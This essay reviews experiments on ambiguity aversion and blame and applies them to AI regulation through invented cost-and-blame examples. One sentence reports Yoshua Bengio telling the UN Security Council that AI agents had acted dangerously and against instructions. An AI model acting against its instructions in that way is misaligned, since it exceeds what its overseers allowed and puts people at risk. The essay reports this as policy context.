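Charness, Karni and Levin (*Ambiguity Attitudes*, 2012) tested whether people change their bets after talking them over. They had 272 students bet $10 on the colour of a slip drawn from an envelope of 36. The students knew how many slips were red (from 9 to 14, depending on the envelope) but not how the rest were split between green and blue. Someone who doesn't mind ambiguity should bet on green or blue when fewer than 12 slips are red, and on red when more than 12 are. By this measure, 60% of the students were neutral, 8% were ambiguity averse, 12% sought ambiguity, and the rest followed no consistent pattern.

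The students then discussed the bets in pairs and chose again. In some sessions, both partners earned an extra $1.25 for a winning bet if they had made the same choices for every envelope. The neutral share rose to 65% without this bonus and 69% with it, mostly because people who had sought ambiguity or chosen inconsistently became neutral. When averse students were paired with neutral ones, nine averse students became neutral and ten neutral students became averse, so neither side had a clear advantage. The published version, *Ambiguity attitudes and social interactions* (2013), however, reports that neutral students persuaded some averse ones when there was a bonus, though less often than they persuaded ambiguity-seeking or inconsistent students.

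A discussion partner is a kind of audience, but this experiment varied the reward for agreeing, and nobody had to answer for a lost bet. *Collective choices under ambiguity* reviews other studies of groups, which found either a move towards ambiguity neutrality after discussion or no significant change. Discussion alone therefore doesn't seem to make committees more ambiguity averse than their members.

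Responsibility for other people's money may matter more. *Collective choices under ambiguity* reports an experiment in which 447 students in Jena could bet €20 on an urn with a known 45% chance of winning, or on the colour of a ball from an urn with an unknown mix of black and white. Anyone who preferred the 45% urn to betting on either colour was ambiguity averse, since at least one colour must have a 50% chance or better. Each student chose once alone and once in a group of three who would all win or lose together. Most students chose the same way both times, and the table shows how many did not.

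| How the group's bet was decided | Averse only when choosing for the group | Averse only when choosing alone |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 13 | 13 |
| Two members drawn at random | 30 | 5 |
| One member drawn at random | 21 | 12 |

The researchers had predicted this because they expected people who impose a choice on others to fear blame for it. The procedure fits this explanation, since the other members saw what the delegates had chosen but did not see individual votes under majority rule. However, the members stayed anonymous, so nobody could blame a delegate by name. A sole delegate should also have had the most to fear, yet the shift was smaller with a sole delegate and not significant in a simple comparison (p = 0.12). This may be because everyone chose before the draw, when each had only a one-in-three chance of becoming the sole delegate. Alternatively, the students may have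 been more careful with other people's money without thinking about blame.

König-Kersting and Trautmann (2016), in *Ambiguity attitudes in decisions for others*, varied accountability among participants choosing on behalf of others. Participants showed the usual pattern: they avoided ambiguity when a gain was moderately likely and sought it when a gain was unlikely. They did so with and without accountability, so accountability evidently isn't necessary for the pattern, though it could still have made it stronger or weaker. For losses, *Ambiguity attitudes in the loss domain* (2018) reports no systematic difference between choosing for oneself and choosing for others. This matters for policy on dangerous technologies, which is largely about avoiding losses.

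In *Are Policymakers Ambiguity Averse?*, Berger and Bosetti report bets by 80 people at the 2015 UN climate conference in Paris. The title's "policymakers" is a loose description, since 43 were climate negotiators and most of the others came from campaign groups and universities. They could bet €50 on either of Ellsberg's two urns, and one participant in 50 would play for real. Forty-six people (57.5%) chose the known urn, 22 were indifferent, and 12 preferred the unknown one. Among 189 university students, 70% preferred the known urn.

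Another of their urns resembles a problem officials often face, because two experts with good track records disagreed about its contents. One said that every ball was red, and the other said that every ball was black. About 51% of the policymakers and 62% of the students preferred the known urn to this one. Working with conflicting forecasts evidently does not remove the dislike of unknown odds.

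Berger and Bosetti measured these attitudes without varying accountability. The policymakers answered an interviewer face to face, while the students worked at computers. If being watched were the main cause of ambiguity aversion, the policymakers might have shown more of it than the students. But the two groups also differed in age, occupation and prize, so the comparison is weak evidence against the social explanation.

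Even a strong dislike of unknown odds does not necessarily make an institution hesitate. Berger and Bosetti cite work showing that ambiguity aversion calls for stricter climate policy, because the odds of serious damage are unknown. Brañas, Cabrales and colleagues tested a similar idea in *The effect of ambiguity in strategic environments*. A model of ambiguity-averse players predicted that people would contribute more to a collective effort when the odds were unknown, but 1,500 people in a representative Spanish sample contributed about the same either way.

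### Why the odds are missing

People's reactions to unknown odds also depend on why they think the odds are unknown. *Attributions for ambiguity in a treatment-decision context* (Stuart, Windschitl and colleagues, 2022) reports three studies in which people chose between two medical treatments with similar chances of success, one of them stated only as a range. Participants tended to avoid that treatment or to be indifferent when the explanation for the range was that different studies had produced different results. They tended to prefer it when the range depended on something they could control, such as applying a cream regularly, or something they were overoptimistic about, such as their own immune system.

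The staff of an AI company might similarly think that the danger from a new model depends on how carefully they test and monitor it, and so find the uncertainty tolerable or even attractive. A regulator who reads conflicting studies of the model doesn't feel this control, so the two could react differently to the uncertainty even if neither fears judgement.

The regulator may also suspect that the company knows more than it has disclosed. In Ellsberg's bet, a better-informed experimenter is harmless because the player picks the colour. But AI companies hold relevant information that outsiders lack. *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, lists training data, safety problems found during development and the results of internal tests (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Caution towards a better-informed party is then reasonable, and to an observer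 it would look much like ambiguity aversion.

### What the mechanism needs

Fear of blame can push an institution away from unknown odds only if other people can see the result and trace it to the decision. They must also assign more blame for a loss at unknown odds than for a loss at known odds, and the institution must have an alternative with known odds.

Bengio and colleagues point out that harms from AI can be diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source, which weakens companies' incentive to prevent them. This should also weaken a regulator's fear of being blamed for those harms. If a criminal uses a chatbot to plan an attack, investigators may find the logs, but nobody can easily trace a gradual decline in people's judgement to a rule that a government failed to pass. If the government does pass the rule, its costs fall on companies that know which regulator to complain about,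 while the harm it prevents never appears. Fear of blame may therefore encourage regulators to delay, whether or not the odds are known.

Unknown odds probably don't always make blame harsher, either. A player who loses on the ambiguous urn can be blamed for passing up a clearer bet, but an official who had no clearer option can say that nobody could have known. How well that excuse works probably depends on why the official didn't know. A regulator who never asked for a company's test results will have more trouble using it than one who asked and learned that no reliable test existed.

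AI policy usually lacks an option with known odds. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which AI changes quickly while evidence about its risks emerges slowly. Governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act early, or leave society exposed if they wait. The odds are unknown either way, so ambiguity aversion in the strict sense favours neither acting nor waiting.

Some decisions about AI do offer a known alternative. Suppose a hospital must choose between a conventional device with a long record of its failure rate and a new AI system that seems slightly better but has no such record. Mature safety-critical industries often have to meet numerical reliability standards, and Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that computer scientists could not yet give comparable assurances about AI. The hospital's choice is close to Ellsberg's, and a manager who fears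 blame has a reason to buy the older device even if the AI system is the better bet on the available information.

The broader idea behind other-evaluation, that people choose what they expect to be easiest to justify, still applies when no option has known probabilities. Which choice is easiest to justify depends on who will ask for the justification.

### A regulator before two audiences

A regulator might have to decide whether to impose a costly rule against a possible harm from AI. In an example with invented numbers, the rule would cost the public 10 units and the harm would cost 200. The regulator's best guess is that the harm has a 10% chance of occurring without the rule and a 5% chance with it. Waiting has an expected cost of 0.10 × 200 = 20 units, and the rule has an expected cost of 10 + 0.05 × 200 = 20 units. The two options are equally good on the merits, so even a little blame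 can determine which one the regulator chooses.

One possible audience is critics of overregulation, who want firm evidence before any rule. They resent the cost of the rule whatever happens, though they too will complain if the regulator waits and a disaster follows. Another is critics of negligence. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, took that side before the UN Security Council in September 2026. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, he described AI agents that had acted dangerously and against instructions, and complained that the companies building the most powerful systems had no convincing technical solutions.

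The table gives the blame that the regulator expects from each audience, in the same units.

| Audience | Rule, no harm | Rule, harm | Wait, no harm | Wait, harm | Expected blame for the rule | Expected blame for waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critics of overregulation | 6 | 6 | 0 | 20 | 6 | 2 |
| Critics of negligence | 1 | 10 | 0 | 40 | 1.45 | 4 |

The regulator waits when judged by critics of overregulation but, given the same evidence, imposes the rule when judged by critics of negligence (0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.45, against 0.10 × 40 = 4).

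So far the example shows only fear of blame, which would have the same effect if everybody agreed on the 10%. Unknown odds matter if the regulator could have defended its decision by citing an agreed figure. Suppose a published estimate of 10% would lead critics of negligence to reduce their blame for waiting from 40 to 12, because the regulator could show that it had weighed the risk. The expected blame for waiting would fall to 1.2, below the 1.45 for the rule, and the regulator would wait. In that case, the lack of an agreed estimate leads the regulator to choose precaution.

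A regulator who faces both people who want a product and people who fear it may look for a decision that both groups will tolerate. Bengio and colleagues report that several AI companies released new models in 2025 with extra safeguards, after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. A company can defend that choice to both groups. But the choice may also have been sensible, so it is not evidence that the companies were trying to avoid blame.

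The explanation is generally hard to test outside the laboratory, because almost any decision can seem to confirm it. Delay could show fear of one audience, and precaution could show fear of another. A proper test requires measuring, before officials decide, whom they expect to answer to. An experimenter could give officials the same file on an AI risk, tell half to expect a hearing on needless regulation and the other half a hearing on preventable harm, and see whether their choices differ. Giving some officials in each group an agreed probability for the risk would show how much of the difference depends on the odds being unknown.

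Chen, Ludvig and Olschewski (2022), in *Decisions for self and others under ambiguity*, planned a related experiment to test whether people facing unknown odds let a computer decide so that they can avoid blame. The experiment concerns handing decisions to computers, not regulating them, but it would help to show whether blame changes how people choose for others.

### Other reasons to wait

Institutions also have reasons not to act that are unrelated to fear of judgment. A rule can cost more than it is likely to save. Experts can also disagree in good faith. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) treats their disagreements as a sign of fundamental uncertainty about where AI is heading. Officials who believe different experts will want different policies, even if none of them fears blame.

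Financial interests can also explain demands for more evidence. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that requiring too much evidence before regulating leads to the systematic neglect of some risks. They point out that appeals to "evidence-based policy" helped to delay regulation and protect industry in debates over tobacco around 1965 and fossil fuels around 1985. A company that wants to avoid a rule has a financial motive to ask for more evidence, so fear of embarrassment adds little to the explanation of its behaviour. Interests and fear can work together, though, if lobbying makes officials expect more blame for acting than for waiting.

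Waiting can also be worthwhile because it brings information. Suppose the regulator's 10% is the average of two equally likely chances of harm, 2% and 18%, and the rule would halve either one. If the chance is 2%, the expected loss is 4 units from waiting and 12 from adopting the rule. If it is 18%, the expected loss is 36 from waiting and 28 from adopting the rule. A regulator who could find out which is true before anything went wrong would wait in the first case and adopt the rule in the second, reducing the average expected loss from 20 units to (4 + 28)/2 = 16.

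Waiting saves 4 units, but delay can cancel that saving. In the 18% case, the rule prevents 18 units of expected harm, and some of that protection is lost if part of the danger comes before the evidence does. This case has a 50% chance, so the average loss is 9 units multiplied by the share of the danger that comes early. Waiting is worthwhile only if that share is below 4/9, or about 44%, and the evidence does arrive. Bengio and colleagues stress how slowly evidence about AI emerges.

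An outsider can get some idea of why a regulator is waiting by checking whether it seeks information. A regulator who waits in order to learn should be funding research and demanding data from companies. Casper and colleagues want governments to do this, arguing that the first aim of AI regulation should be to help identify, study and deliberate about risks. A regulator who mainly fears blame has less reason to look, because a published estimate might show that waiting had been the worse choice all along. Officials may also neglect research for other reasons, such as a small budget.

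### Judging the decision instead of its result

If fear of blame distorts decisions, an obvious remedy is to judge officials on how they decided instead of on what happened next. Researchers call this process accountability, as opposed to outcome accountability. In the regulator's table, the blame for waiting would then be the same whether or not harm followed, because the outcome doesn't change how good the decision was. If the audience also recognised that the two options were equally good on the merits, it would blame the regulator equally for either one, and the regulator could ignore blame when choosing.

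But people who ignore results can still be prejudiced against a decision. The critics of overregulation already give the rule 6 units of blame whatever happens. In the classroom questionnaire by Trautmann and colleagues, students chose the known urn more often when they might have to explain their choice, even though there was no result to judge. If people expect their judges to regard choosing unknown odds as a poor decision in itself, having to explain their process may make them more ambiguity averse.

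Process accountability is therefore more promising where people have agreed beforehand what a good decision would look like. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes two approaches that companies and governments were developing. Under one, new evidence of a risk triggers specific protective measures. Under the other, developers must provide evidence of safety before they release a model. With a trigger in place, a regulator can defend waiting until the evidence appears and acting once it does, however events turn out. Where developers must show safety first, the decision to release needs defending. Somebody still has to set the trigger or decide how much evidence of safety is enough, usually without good numbers, and others will judge that person too.
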